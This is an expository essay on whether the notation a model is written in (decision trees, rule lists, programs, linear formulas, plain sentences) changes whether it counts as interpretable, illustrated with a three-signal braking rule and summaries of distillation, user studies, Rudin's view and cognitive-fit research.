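# Does the choice of representation language change what counts as an interpretable model?

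## The same policy as a tree, a program, a formula and a paragraph

In machine learning, interpretability is how well a person can understand how a model gets from its inputs to its outputs. People ask for it when someone has to answer for a decision, such as a lender who turns down an applicant or an engineer who approves a car's driving software. Researchers commonly call small decision trees, short lists of rules and simple formulas interpretable, but not neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of weighted sums, with weights learned from data.

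People apply the label "interpretable" to kinds of model, but the same policy can often be written as a tree, a program, a formula or a paragraph of English, and people will call some of these interpretable and others not. It is then unclear whether the label describes the policy's decisions, the notation, or the notation together with a particular reader who has a particular question.

### One braking rule in five forms

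A *policy* is a rule that maps each situation a system can be in to an action. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) defines it in nearly the same way, as a mapping "from the state of the world to actions". The word comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over many steps. A *classifier*, which sorts a single case into a category (such as whether a loan will default), is the one-step case. A policy in this sense specifies what the system does but not how that behaviour is written down.

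A *model* is a policy written down in a definite form from which a person or a machine can work out the action. The *representation language* is the notation of that form and the building blocks it allows, so two decision trees that use different building blocks are in different languages. The building blocks can greatly affect how closely a tree matches the policy it copies. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained decision trees to copy the neural networks that steer small teams of simulated drones. Trees that could test only the raw observations, 14 numbers for position, velocity and local sensing, matched the network's action 78.2% of the time. Trees that could use 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, matched it 97.9% of the time.

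Now take a car with three warning signs to go on: the car ahead is close (C), the gap is closing fast (F), and the road is wet (W). Each letter stands for 1 when the sign is present and 0 when it is absent. The policy is to brake when at least two of the three signs are present. Three yes-or-no signs make eight possible situations, and the car brakes in four of them. A decision tree, which is a flow chart of tests that ends in an action, needs five tests and six end points, or leaves, for this policy:

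```
Car ahead close?
├─ yes: Gap closing fast?
│       ├─ yes: BRAKE
│       └─ no:  Road wet?
│               ├─ yes: BRAKE
│               └─ no:  carry on
└─ no:  Gap closing fast?
        ├─ yes: Road wet?
        │       ├─ yes: BRAKE
        │       └─ no:  carry on
        └─ no:  carry on
```

The table below shows the tree alongside four other forms. Disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a list of "and" conditions joined by "or". A linear formula multiplies each input by a weight (here always 1), adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. The last column works through a situation in which the car ahead is close, the gap is steady and the road is wet.

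| Form | The braking policy in that form | Working for C = 1, F = 0, W = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | The chart above | Close: yes. Closing fast: no. Wet: yes. Brake |
| DNF | (C and F) or (C and W) or (F and W) | The pair "C and W" holds. Brake |
| Line of code | `brake = (F or W) if C else (F and W)` | C holds, so "F or W" decides, and W holds. Brake |
| Linear formula | Brake when C + F + W ≥ 2 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Brake |
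| Sentence | Brake when at least two of the three warning signs are present. | A close car and a wet road make two. Brake |

The five forms agree in all eight situations, which are few enough to check by hand, so they are five models of the same policy.

### Rewriting a policy and imitating it

Moving from one row of that table to another is *exact rewriting*, which means putting a model into another language without changing its output on any input. This is hard for realistic models. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) start from an ensemble, a set of decision trees that vote on each case, and search for the smallest single tree that always gives the same answer, which they call "a new representation of the same classifier". Although the inputs are real numbers and there are infinitely many of them, the thresholds in the ensemble's trees divide the input space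 into finitely many boxes. The vote is constant within each box, so a tree that matches the ensemble on every box matches it everywhere. But ten inputs with nine thresholds each already make ten billion boxes. Vidal and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given tree is faithful to the ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Their search still succeeds on many datasets of practical size.

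For neural networks, researchers usually settle for *distillation*, which means training a simpler model to imitate a complex one. The two then agree only approximately, and *fidelity* is the measure of how often they do:

fidelity = (test situations in which both models give the same output) ÷ (all test situations)

Farooq and Iqbal computed their 97.9% in this way, on 20,000 situations that they had kept out of the trees' training.

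A fidelity figure depends on the situations tested. Suppose someone distils the braking policy from driving records collected in a desert and gets "brake when the car ahead is close and the gap is closing fast". If all situations count equally, this copy's fidelity to the original is 100% on dry roads, 50% on wet roads and 75% overall, since it matches in six of the eight situations.

This problem is worse for policies that act step after step. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, warn that even a small copying error can lead the copy into situations unlike the ones it learned on. An episode in the drone simulation runs for up to 200 steps, so a tree with 97.9% fidelity would depart from the network about four times per drone if the mismatches fell evenly. A common remedy is to let the copy act, record the situations it reaches,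 look up what the original would have done in each, and retrain. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, found that copies trained this way earned more reward on control and robot-simulation tasks than copies trained only on situations the original had visited.

Fidelity is also distinct from how well the copy does its job. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports the two separately because a controller's performance alone does not show how closely it matches the network it came from. A copy can differ from its original and perform just as well. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) simplified an equation that predicts credit default, keeping only the direction of each retained input's effect. The simplified rule scored 0.381 on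 a standard measure of predictive performance, against 0.380 for the full equation. Yet the two ranked applicants differently, with a rank agreement of 0.744, where 1 means identical order. (Rank agreement is only loosely related to fidelity as defined above, since it compares orderings and not final decisions.) Studies of larger networks report similar results. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) showed that a distilled network can predict very differently from its original even when it has the capacity to match it perfectly, and *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a distilled language model's performance and its agreement with its original.

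In other cases the copy is a clearly worse policy. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to swing up and balance a simulated pendulum, then distilled it into a tree at most five tests deep. The network's average reward was −191 and the tree's was −1,251, where higher is better. They conclude that someone who studies such a tree cannot be sure of interpreting the original policy at all. They propose training the tree directly, so that people read the same model that acts. Prose explanations based on a distilled tree can have the same problem, because even an accurate description of an unfaithful tree will mislead people about the agent. The method in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, distils an agent's policy into a tree and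 bases its explanation of the agent's behaviour on that tree.

Many published comparisons change the policy along with the language. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared how well people could follow trees, linear models and small neural networks, but they trained each model separately. They sensibly chose artificial data so simple that every kind of model could reach 100% accuracy on the test cases. This keeps the policies close together on those cases but doesn't make them the same policy, so differences in how well people followed the models may come partly from what the models compute as well as from how they are represented.

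### Working out one output and taking in the whole

*Simulatability* is how well a reader can work out a model's output from its written form. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) begins with a strict version, which requires that a person be able to contemplate the entire model at once and step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A decision tree can meet the second requirement without meeting the first, because the number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of the path from the first test to a leaf. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation needed for a single output.

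In the drone trees, a single decision is much easier to follow than the whole policy. At a depth of 15, checking one move by one drone takes at most 15 tests, which is a few minutes' work. The whole tree has about 1,800 tests, and someone who only reads it through probably couldn't say what it does in general.

The braking policy is small, but the two readings already rank its forms differently. If the car ahead is close and the gap is closing fast, a reader of the tree needs only two tests and doesn't have to check the road. A reader who follows the linear formula as written looks up three values, does two additions and makes a comparison. The tree takes two tests in four of the eight situations and three in the other four, with no arithmetic, so working out one output takes less work with the tree than with the formula.

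The formula shows at once that the three signs count equally, since each letter appears once with the same weight. In the tree, which has eleven nodes, the test for a close car appears once, at the top, while each of the other two tests appears twice, lower down. A reader has to compare the branches to discover that the signs are interchangeable. The formula is therefore better for taking in the whole model, and its advantage grows with the number of signs. The two abilities interact, because a reader who has grasped that any two signs are enough will stop counting at two, whatever the formula prescribes.

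Kohler and colleagues found a similar reversal without human readers. They unfolded each policy into plain sequential code, a step discussed in a later section, then measured how long the code took to compute one action and its size in bytes. Time stood in for the effort of working out one output, and size for the effort of reading the whole policy. On simple control tasks, trees were faster than neural networks, but networks could be smaller. The two measurements clearly did not produce a single ranking, though how well they track human effort is a separate question.

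Writers now often conflate the two readings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model "simulatable" only if a person can both survey it as a whole and use it to compute the output for a particular input, and it limits the depth of its decision trees accordingly. The drone trees fail that standard, even if each single decision is easy to trace. When an author says only that a model is simulatable, readers can't tell which of the two abilities the author means.

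### What user studies measure

Experiments are needed to find out whether people can do these things. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) lists accuracy and completion time as the usual objective measures, and various rating scales as the usual subjective ones. Studies have tended to favour ratings. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites reviews which found that many studies of explanation methods either did not test them on users or relied heavily on reported satisfaction, trust and confidence. It considers tests of users' understanding less subjective and easier to compare across studies.

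Accuracy can be measured in more than one way. Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of 930. Each participant calculated the output of a tree, a logistic regression (a linear formula with a fixed curve that turns its total into a probability) and a small neural network, then said what each model would do after a small change to the input. Guessing would have been right half the time.

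| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% |

People could therefore run the network somewhat better than chance when a worksheet led them through the arithmetic. On the changed input, where they had no blanks to fill in, their answers were statistically indistinguishable from guesses. Some participants needed more than half an hour for a network, which the percentages don't reflect. The amount of work also varies by input within a single model. In an example tree from Slack and colleagues, one input takes 17 elementary operations and another takes 32.

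Confidence is another separate quantity, because people can be confidently wrong. Tambwekar and colleagues included it in their score. They showed 231 people clips of a simulated car on a highway and asked them to predict the car's next actions, four times without an explanation of its policy and four times with one. The explanation was a tree, a text, a simplified text or a program. They weighted each answer from 0.2 to 1 by the participant's stated confidence, then added it if it was right and subtracted it if it was wrong. The score was the total with the explanation minus the total without it.

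Readers of the tree predicted more of the car's actions correctly than readers of either text, but participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. A researcher who had collected only ratings would therefore have recommended a different format from one who had collected only predictions.

A test can also be too easy to separate the forms. Lumadjeng and colleagues showed finance professionals and AI researchers four versions of a classifier: an equation, a rule in words, a scorecard with points, and a tally such as "at least 6 of these 7 conditions", which is a larger version of the braking policy's form. With each version, 92–100% of participants correctly answered how a stated condition affected the prediction. That question is much easier than working out an output, so the result does not show that the four forms are equally simulatable. Participants did find all three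 simplified versions easier than the equation. For practical use, the finance professionals most often chose the rule in words, while the AI researchers mostly chose the scorecard or the tally. With 34 people in this comparison, the split is suggestive at best.

Some experiments measure what people do after reading an explanation, rather than the model's output. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) had people direct a simulated car through a city with help from an assistant that always explained its advice but was wrong about 30% of the time. They recorded how much of the wrong advice people accepted, how many mistakes they made, how long they spent considering the advice and which explanations they preferred. On average, people preferred explanations in plain language and made the fewest mistakes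 with them, but individuals did not always prefer the form that served them best. A form that helps people catch bad suggestions may not help them predict a policy's next action.

Researchers who accept these distinctions still disagree about what makes a model interpretable. Some say that certain kinds of model, such as small trees and short formulas, are interpretable in themselves, while others say it depends on the model's form, the reader and the question. Another proposal is to write every model in one common language and compare the models in that language.

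## The view that some kinds of model are interpretable in themselves

On the class-based view, whether a model is interpretable depends on what kind of model it is, regardless of who reads it. Someone who needs an interpretable system should therefore train an interpretable model from the start, such as a short rule list, instead of training a neural network and explaining it afterwards.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

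The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for this view. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she writes that an interpretable model usually has a constrained form, so that it is either useful to someone or consistent with known facts about the domain, such as that more debt never lowers the risk of default. She calls a model a *black box* if it is either too complicated for anyone to understand or secret because a company owns it.

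Rudin mainly criticises explaining a black box with a distilled copy. If the copy agreed with the original on every input, people could use it instead of the black box. If it agrees on 90% of inputs, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the people who receive the explanations can't tell which. Even if the two models agree closely, they may use different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Because the linear model depended on race, ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend on race only through inputs that correlate with it, such as age and criminal history.

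Rudin's alternative is a list of three rules that an algorithm learned from data on Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The list is about as accurate on those data as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. It also leaves less room for clerical error. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain a mistake.

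The rule list and COMPAS make errors at similar rates but may flag different people, so the rule list is not a translation of COMPAS. Rudin expects such replacements to exist in many domains, because finite data usually allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large enough set of them probably includes a simple one. Her advice is therefore to change the policy along with the language. That is sensible for someone building a system, but successfully replacing one policy with another can't show whether the same policy becomes easier to understand in another notation.

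Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, turn the idea into a general recipe. Among the models that satisfy a set of interpretability constraints, an algorithm looks for the one that minimises

average error on the training data + C × interpretability penalty

where C sets how much accuracy the designer would give up for a more readable model. The decision to use a tree is itself one of the constraints. A common penalty is the number of conditions in the model. If each condition costs 0.01, the algorithm adds one only when it removes at least one percentage point of training error.

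Even the leading defenders of the view that some kinds of model are interpretable in themselves limit it to certain types of data. Rudin and colleagues call small trees and linear models with few terms "fully interpretable" for tables of meaningful features, such as age or number of past strokes, because people can understand the whole calculation. They don't extend this to photographs, where a model that used only a few pixels would be small but no easier to understand.

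### What a restricted language makes possible

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to policies that act step after step. Verma and colleagues search for policies in a small programming language with constants, basic operations such as addition and comparison, a way to read a sensor at a chosen moment, and a way to combine its last few readings. A template called a *sketch* narrows the search further. For a simulated racing car, the sketch admits only programs that switch between controllers of a standard engineering type, which compute an action from the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate of change. Verma and colleagues define readability through the language and the sketch, which, they write, "characterize what we consider" interpretable.

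Their program for acceleration shows what the restrictions achieve. It uses only two of the 29 available sensors, the car's position across the track and its engine speed. Its two branches contain the same controller with the same coefficients and differ only in the target engine speed, which is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. A reader can find all this in a few minutes, because the inputs have names, every action traces back to one branch, and there are few kinds of operation to learn. Nobody could find it by reading the weights of a neural network. Working out how hard the car will accelerate at a given moment takes more work, because the reader has to multiply three quantities by 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79 and add the results.

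The readable policies performed worse than the neural ones, but they drove more smoothly and transferred more easily to tracks not used in training.

A restricted language can also help a computer reason about a policy. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, distilled neural networks into decision trees so that they could prove things about the trees. One of their test cases is a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and the player loses if it gets past the paddle at the bottom. The proof works in three steps:

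1. A tree divides all possible situations into regions and takes one action in each. The ball moves in straight lines between bounces, so the tree and the game together reduce to a large set of linear inequalities.
2. The ball has a minimum vertical speed. If the player never misses, a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen must be back there within 40 steps, and from then on the same argument applies again.
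3. A solver therefore only has to search for a starting position from which the ball fails to return. If there is none, the policy never loses.

The solver found such a position, and Bastani and colleagues removed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer. They report that checking trees this way scales far better than the methods available for neural networks.

This result is the firmest support for the class-based view because it doesn't depend on who reads the tree, but it supports a claim about verification rather than interpretability. Bastani and colleagues distinguish their aim from that of researchers who distil trees for interpretability, and the trees they call relatively small have up to 1,000 nodes.

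### What the user studies compared

There is less evidence from human readers. In an early survey, users judged decision trees more understandable than rule-based models. They also found models harder to understand as complexity grew, at least for one of the survey's two datasets.

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) gave fifteen participants a decision tree, a decision list (a chain of if-then rules read from the top) and a small neural network. Each model was a policy for cart pole, a standard simulation in which a cart is pushed left or right to keep a pole upright. Participants worked out each model's action in five situations, then rated how interpretable and usable the model was. They rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster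 with them (p < 0.0001 in each case). The hypotheses concerned ratings and times, not how many actions participants predicted correctly.

As in Slack and colleagues' comparison, the models differed in policy as well as in notation. The tree balanced the pole almost perfectly, with an average reward of 499.5 against 500 for the best policies, while the list averaged 414.4. The network was a sample with its weights simplified to make the arithmetic bearable. This probably helped the network, since participants who later saw a full one consistently said they would have abandoned the task. So the study is decent evidence that people would rather work with a small tree than with a network of ordinary size, but not that notation alone explains the preference.

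The user study in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) has a similar problem. The paper introduces INTERPRETER, a method that distils neural networks into short Python programs. In the study, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated Pong policies from four methods on scales from 0 to 10, and INTERPRETER's program scored highest for explainability, interpretability, trust and ease of correction. However, each method had produced its own policy, and one of the competitors was a set of long polynomials over the last four observed states of the game. The instructions also told participants that they only needed to understand the principle of each policy and did not have to read it carefully, so their ratings are best taken as first impressions of four notations.

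Kohler and colleagues' edits to the programs are more persuasive. Their Pong program tested the height of the opponent's paddle, which is 99.9% correlated with the height of the ball in normal play. A policy that relies on it fails when the opponent stands still. They replaced the opponent's height with the ball's in the code. Without retraining, the edited program played as well as before in the normal game and kept its performance against a motionless opponent. In Seaquest, another game, one added instruction raised the share of cases in which the player rescued at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%. These edits show that someone who knows what flaw to look for can find and repair it in a short program with named inputs. The researchers knew about both flaws from earlier work, so the edits don't show whether a reader would have discovered them unprompted.

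Authors often skip such tests and classify models by their structure. Kohler and colleagues, for example, label eight methods either "interpretable" or merely "explainable" in a summary table, although their user study covered only four of them.

### Deep trees, slanted boundaries and networks as code

Lipton raised the standard objection that neither trees nor rule lists are interpretable just because of their form, since a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Kohler and colleagues apply this objection to the trees of Bastani and colleagues, which they think have too many rules to count as interpretable.

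Rudin would not disagree, and complains that standard tree-learning algorithms may use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy, with results that tend to be inaccurate, uninterpretable or both. Rudin also argues that a large model's decisions can still have short explanations. Suppose a lender's model is a DNF with hundreds of "and" conditions, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan. A rejected applicant needs to see only one condition that applies, such as a recent missed payment together with a high share of overdue accounts. An approval has no such short explanation, because it requires every condition to fail, and Rudin's example assumes that the lender doesn't have to justify approvals.

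A different objection starts from policies that are simple but that trees express badly. Take the rule "move up when the ball is higher than the paddle", with both heights between 0 and 1. On a graph of ball height against paddle height, the boundary between moving up and not moving up is the slanted line y = x. An ordinary tree compares one input at a time with a fixed number, so it can only approximate that line with a staircase. One way to build the staircase is to cut the paddle's range into k equal bands and, within each band, compare the ball's height with the middle of the band. This takes 2k − 1 tests. In each band the tree is wrong in two small triangles with a combined area of 1/(4k²), so if all pairs of heights are equally likely, its total error is

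k × 1/(4k²) = 1/(4k)

Reducing the error to 1% therefore takes 25 bands and 49 tests, and no finite number of tests reduces it to zero. An oblique tree can test the difference between the two heights, so it needs only one test and makes no errors.

Kohler and colleagues found that on Atari games, trees limited to one input per test never came close to the original networks' scores, even with many nodes. When they allowed tests on the difference between two inputs, programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six of eight games.

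Defenders of the class-based view can add differences to the language, but it is hard to say where to stop. A neural network with fixed weights is also a program, made of multiplications, additions and comparisons. The language of Verma and colleagues, before the sketch narrows it, should already be rich enough to write out a small network. The sketch and a search that tries shorter programs first keep networks out.

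The natural reply to all three objections is that the claim was always limited to small models with meaningful inputs. This is a fair reading of Rudin, and it preserves part of the view, since anyone can count a model's conditions without consulting its readers. But the kind of model then matters much less. A tree with 1,000 nodes would not qualify, a tiny network might, and whether a policy has a small tree at all depends on the tests that the language allows. The size limit also depends on readers, because Rudin bases it on the psychological finding that people can handle seven plus or minus two items at once.

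The condition that inputs be meaningful is even harder to check from the model alone. Kohler and colleagues argue that differences between two inputs remain easy to understand because they represent things like distances, which is true in Pong. But INTERPRETER also distilled an expert's rule for fertilising maize, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The resulting program gives exactly the same doses using only five tests, all on named inputs. One test checks whether the nitrogen level minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5. An agronomist confirmed that the program relies on sensible inputs, but the three dates appear nowhere in it, so a farmer who wanted to know when to fertilise would do better with the expert's rule.

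## The view that interpretability depends on the reader, the question and the form

The maize program and the expert's rule give the same doses but suit different readers. On the relational view, such cases are normal because a model is interpretable only relative to a reader, a question and the form in which the reader sees the policy. A claim that a model is interpretable is therefore incomplete, and can't be checked, unless it specifies all three.

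### Equal information, unequal work

The idea is older than research on interpretable machine learning. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, asked why diagrams help people solve problems when a written description contains the same facts. They call two representations *informationally equivalent* if a reader could construct each from the other. The two are also *computationally equivalent* if every inference that is quick and easy to draw from either is quick and easy to draw from the other. Waszek (2022), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences*, traces the distinction to a debate in the 1970s about whether people think in mental images.

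Larkin and Simon's simplest example is a physics problem with three pulleys and two weights, in which the solver has to find how heavy the second weight must be to balance the first. They wrote the facts once as a list of formal sentences and once as data arranged by location, as in a diagram, then traced how a simple problem-solver would use each. Both versions use the same physics rules and reach the same answer (five times as heavy) in the same seven steps. With the list, the solver has to look at 138 items. The last step alone takes 31, because the solver must go through the whole list to make sure that no other rope holds up the second weight. With the diagram, the next fact is nearly always at a neighbouring location, so the solver does almost no searching. These counts come from a model that reads its list in order, not from timing people, and a more efficient way of searching the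 list would narrow the gap.

Larkin and Simon treat the operations a reader performs on a representation as part of the representation. A chess expert sees at a glance that a line of squares is open towards the other side of the board, while a beginner sees only separate empty squares. Someone who reads Russian in Cyrillic and English in Roman letters will struggle to read Russian in Roman letters. Physics students who have not learned to draw inferences from diagrams will find even good ones useless.

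The five forms of the braking policy are informationally equivalent, since a reader could use any of them to work out what the policy does in all eight situations and then write the other four forms. Whether they are computationally equivalent depends on the question. A reader who wants to know what happens in one particular case has less work to do with the tree than with the formula.

To answer "which sign matters most?", a reader can count the situations in which changing one sign alone changes the action. With the tree, this takes twelve comparisons, one for each of the three signs under each of the four combinations of the other two. Each sign changes the action in two of the four combinations, so all three matter equally. A hasty reader might pick the close car because it is at the top, although the tree could have started with any of the signs. A reader of the formula only has to notice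 that the weights are equal.

That advantage depends on the particular formula and on a reader whose shortcut happens to work on it, so it doesn't extend to linear formulas in general. The same policy can be written as "Brake when 3C + 2F + 2W ≥ 4", because any two signs add up to at least 4 and no single sign exceeds 3. Someone who assumes that the largest weight marks the most important sign will then wrongly choose the close car.

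### Notations that match the question

Researchers who study how people read programs reached a similar view. In *When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs*, Green and Petre (1992) criticise the claim that visual programming languages are inherently better than textual ones, which closely resembles the claim that trees are inherently interpretable. According to Gilmore and Green's alternative, the *match-mismatch hypothesis*, people solve a problem better when the structure of the notation matches the structure of the problem (Blackwell, Whitley and colleagues, *Cognitive Factors in Programming with Diagrams*). Nested "if-then-else" statements suit *forward* questions, which ask what action follows from given conditions. A "do-if" notation, which lists each action with its conditions, suits *backward* questions, which ask what conditions lead to a given action.

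The braking tree has the nested structure, and the DNF is a do-if statement. An engineer who asks when the car brakes can read the three pairs from the DNF, but has to trace three leaves back to the top of the tree to get the same answer.

Green, Petre and Bellamy tested the hypothesis in 1991 on LabVIEW, a commercial language whose programs look like circuit diagrams. According to *Visual Depiction of Decision Statements* (Kiper, Auernheimer and Ames, 1997), five people with at least six months' experience of LabVIEW answered 16 timed questions about small sets of decision rules. They saw two textual and two LabVIEW notations. In each pair, one structure suited forward questions and the other suited backward ones. Which structure was faster depended on the direction of the question (p = 0.028), as the hypothesis implies. But the effect was smaller than the experimenters had expected, and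 people took about twice as long with the diagrams as with the text. So matching the notation to the question matters, but a notation can also be slow for every question. Blackwell and colleagues add that a later study confirmed the hypothesis for text but not for Petri nets, another kind of diagram.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Conditional program statements and their comprehensibility to professional programmers*, Green compared ordinary nested statements with a version that repeats the condition, with "not wet" where a program would normally have "else". The repetition adds no information, but programmers answered backward questions 7% faster with it, probably because they had less searching to do.

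Vessey's *cognitive fit theory* applies the same reasoning to tables and graphs. Studies comparing them had contradicted each other, and Vessey attributed this to differences in the tasks. *Task-Representation Fit's Impact on Cognitive Effort* (Bačić and Henry, 2018) describes the theory as holding that people answer faster and more accurately when the format emphasises the kind of information the task requires, and that otherwise they must first convert the information into that kind.

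In *Cognitive Fit*, Vessey and Galletta (1991) gave 128 MBA students a year's deposits and withdrawals as either a graph or a table. A spatial question asked which month had the greatest difference between deposits and withdrawals, and a symbolic question asked for a specific amount (*Decision making with visualizations*, 2018). Students did markedly better on symbolic questions when they had the table. The evidence that graphs helped with spatial questions was weaker, and tables even led to more accurate answers on them. Matching the format to individual students' skills added little to the benefit of matching it to the question. The question therefore mattered more than the reader in this experiment, though MBA students are a fairly uniform group.

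The theory's proposed mechanism, that a good fit saves effort, has only partial support. Bačić and Henry measured effort directly in 68 people. Fit affected effort only in the more complex tasks, and effort affected how quickly people answered but not how accurately.

The theory's categories are also coarse. *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to decision models. It classes trees and questions about relations in the data as spatial, and tables as symbolic. "Which sign matters most?" is a question about relations, so a tree should help answer it, but the braking tree doesn't. To find out whether a form fits a question, one has to count the steps needed to answer the question with that form, as Larkin and Simon did.

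Keller and colleagues also found evidence that readers differ. They had 186 people, nearly all without military experience, learn a rule for classifying vehicles at a checkpoint as hostile or not. Each person got the rule in one of three forms: a sparse tree that can stop after one or two questions, a complete tree that always asks all three, or a table of risks. All three forms give the same classification for each of the eight combinations of answers. In a surprise test 12 to 15 minutes later, people's reconstructions classified 98% of the combinations correctly for the sparse tree, 91% for the complete tree and 82% for the table. Recall varied with numeracy for the complete tree and the table but not for the sparse tree. The statistical support for that pattern is thin (p = 0.045), but the relational view would predict it.

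### Doshi-Velez and Kim's framework

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) built a research programme on this view. They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". They complain that researchers often declare a class of models interpretable, on the basis that "you'll know it when you see it", and then look for the best model in it. They grant that such judgments are reasonable to a point, but such judgments can't show whether all models in the class are equally interpretable, or how a model with few input features compares with one that has few prototypes (typical examples it compares new cases to).

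Their argument starts from why people want explanations. Nobody needs one for a machine that sorts mail by postcode, because people have tested such machines thoroughly and trust them. People need explanations when designers can't fully specify what they want, for instance because they can't list every scenario in which a car might fail. The gaps in the specification vary between applications, so explanations have to supply different information in each.

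Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore want researchers to match their tests to their claims. The strongest evidence comes from testing the intended users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. A less demanding test gives lay people a simplified task, such as working out a model's output or saying what would have to change for the output to be different. For example, if a model brakes only when the car ahead is close and the road is wet, changing either condition would stop it from braking. The least demanding test replaces people with a proxy such as the size of a tree, which they accept once experiments with people have validated it. This leaves room for the class-based view, since "small tree" can serve as a proxy for interpretability wherever someone has shown that small trees help.

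They then list factors that might determine which explanations work where. On the side of the task, these are whether the user wants to understand a general pattern or a single decision, which part of the problem is unspecified and how badly, how much time the user has, and what the user already knows. On the side of the explanation, the factors concern *cognitive chunks*, the basic units in which an explanation is written. The braking policy illustrates them:

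| Factor | In the braking policy |
|---|---|
| Form of the chunks | Single signs in the tree and the formula, pairs of signs in the DNF |
| Number of chunks | Five tests in the tree, three pairs in the DNF, three terms in the formula |
| Compositionality (building new chunks from old ones) | Define N as the number of signs present, then brake when N is at least 2 |
| Monotonicity and other interactions | An extra warning sign never stops the car from braking |
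| Uncertainty | None, unless the car braked only with some probability |

Readers differ in what they count as one chunk. A clinician may treat "developmental disease" as a single unit where someone else needs a list of diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim present the factors as hypotheses, some of which experimenters have since tested. They also suggest finding factors more systematically by filling in a large matrix, with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and people's performance as entries, and then looking for statistical patterns. This would be expensive because each entry would need its own experiment.

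### The charge of subjectivity

Interpretability can depend on the reader without being a matter of the reader's opinion. Similarly, how much salt dissolves depends on the liquid and its temperature, and chemists who fix both get the same figure. A critic may object that claims about interpretability can't be compared if they depend on the reader, but they can be when they specify the same kind of reader.

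Experiments on readers can be repeated in the same way, and researchers can use them to measure differences between readers. Kiper and colleagues reran the LabVIEW experiment with nine programmers who had little or no experience of the language. The programmers were again faster with text, averaging 57 and 67 seconds for the textual notations and 107 and 193 seconds for the diagrams. Technical staff who were not programmers were also slower with diagrams, but by a smaller percentage than the programmers (p = 0.042).

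Ratings, such as those Tambwekar and colleagues collected, reflect opinion. Vessey and Galletta's students, for example, said they preferred tables to graphs. Researchers can report such preferences separately from the number of correct answers.

The charge that claims become incomparable has more force, because different questions can produce different rankings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain reader needs 4 seconds for a forward question and 9 for a backward one with a tree, but 6 and 5 seconds with a DNF. If a share p of the questions are forward, the average times are

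tree: 4p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 5p

DNF: 6p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + p

The two are equal at p = 2/3, so the tree is faster overall only if more than two thirds of the questions are forward. Given the mix of questions, we can compare the two forms exactly. Otherwise, we can call one better overall only if it is better for every question.

Specifying the reader also takes some care. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) sort the people who need explanations into developers, operators such as doctors, validators such as auditors, and the subjects of decisions. They group people by knowledge and goals because job titles can mislead and one person may have several roles. For example, a developer who audits a model has a validator's questions but can still read code.

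### Whether form is only an interface

Another objection is that these measurements are correct but do not concern interpretability. On this view, people in the experiments respond to a *display*, the text or picture that shows them the model. If a clear model has a confusing display, the fault is in the interface and a better designer can fix it.

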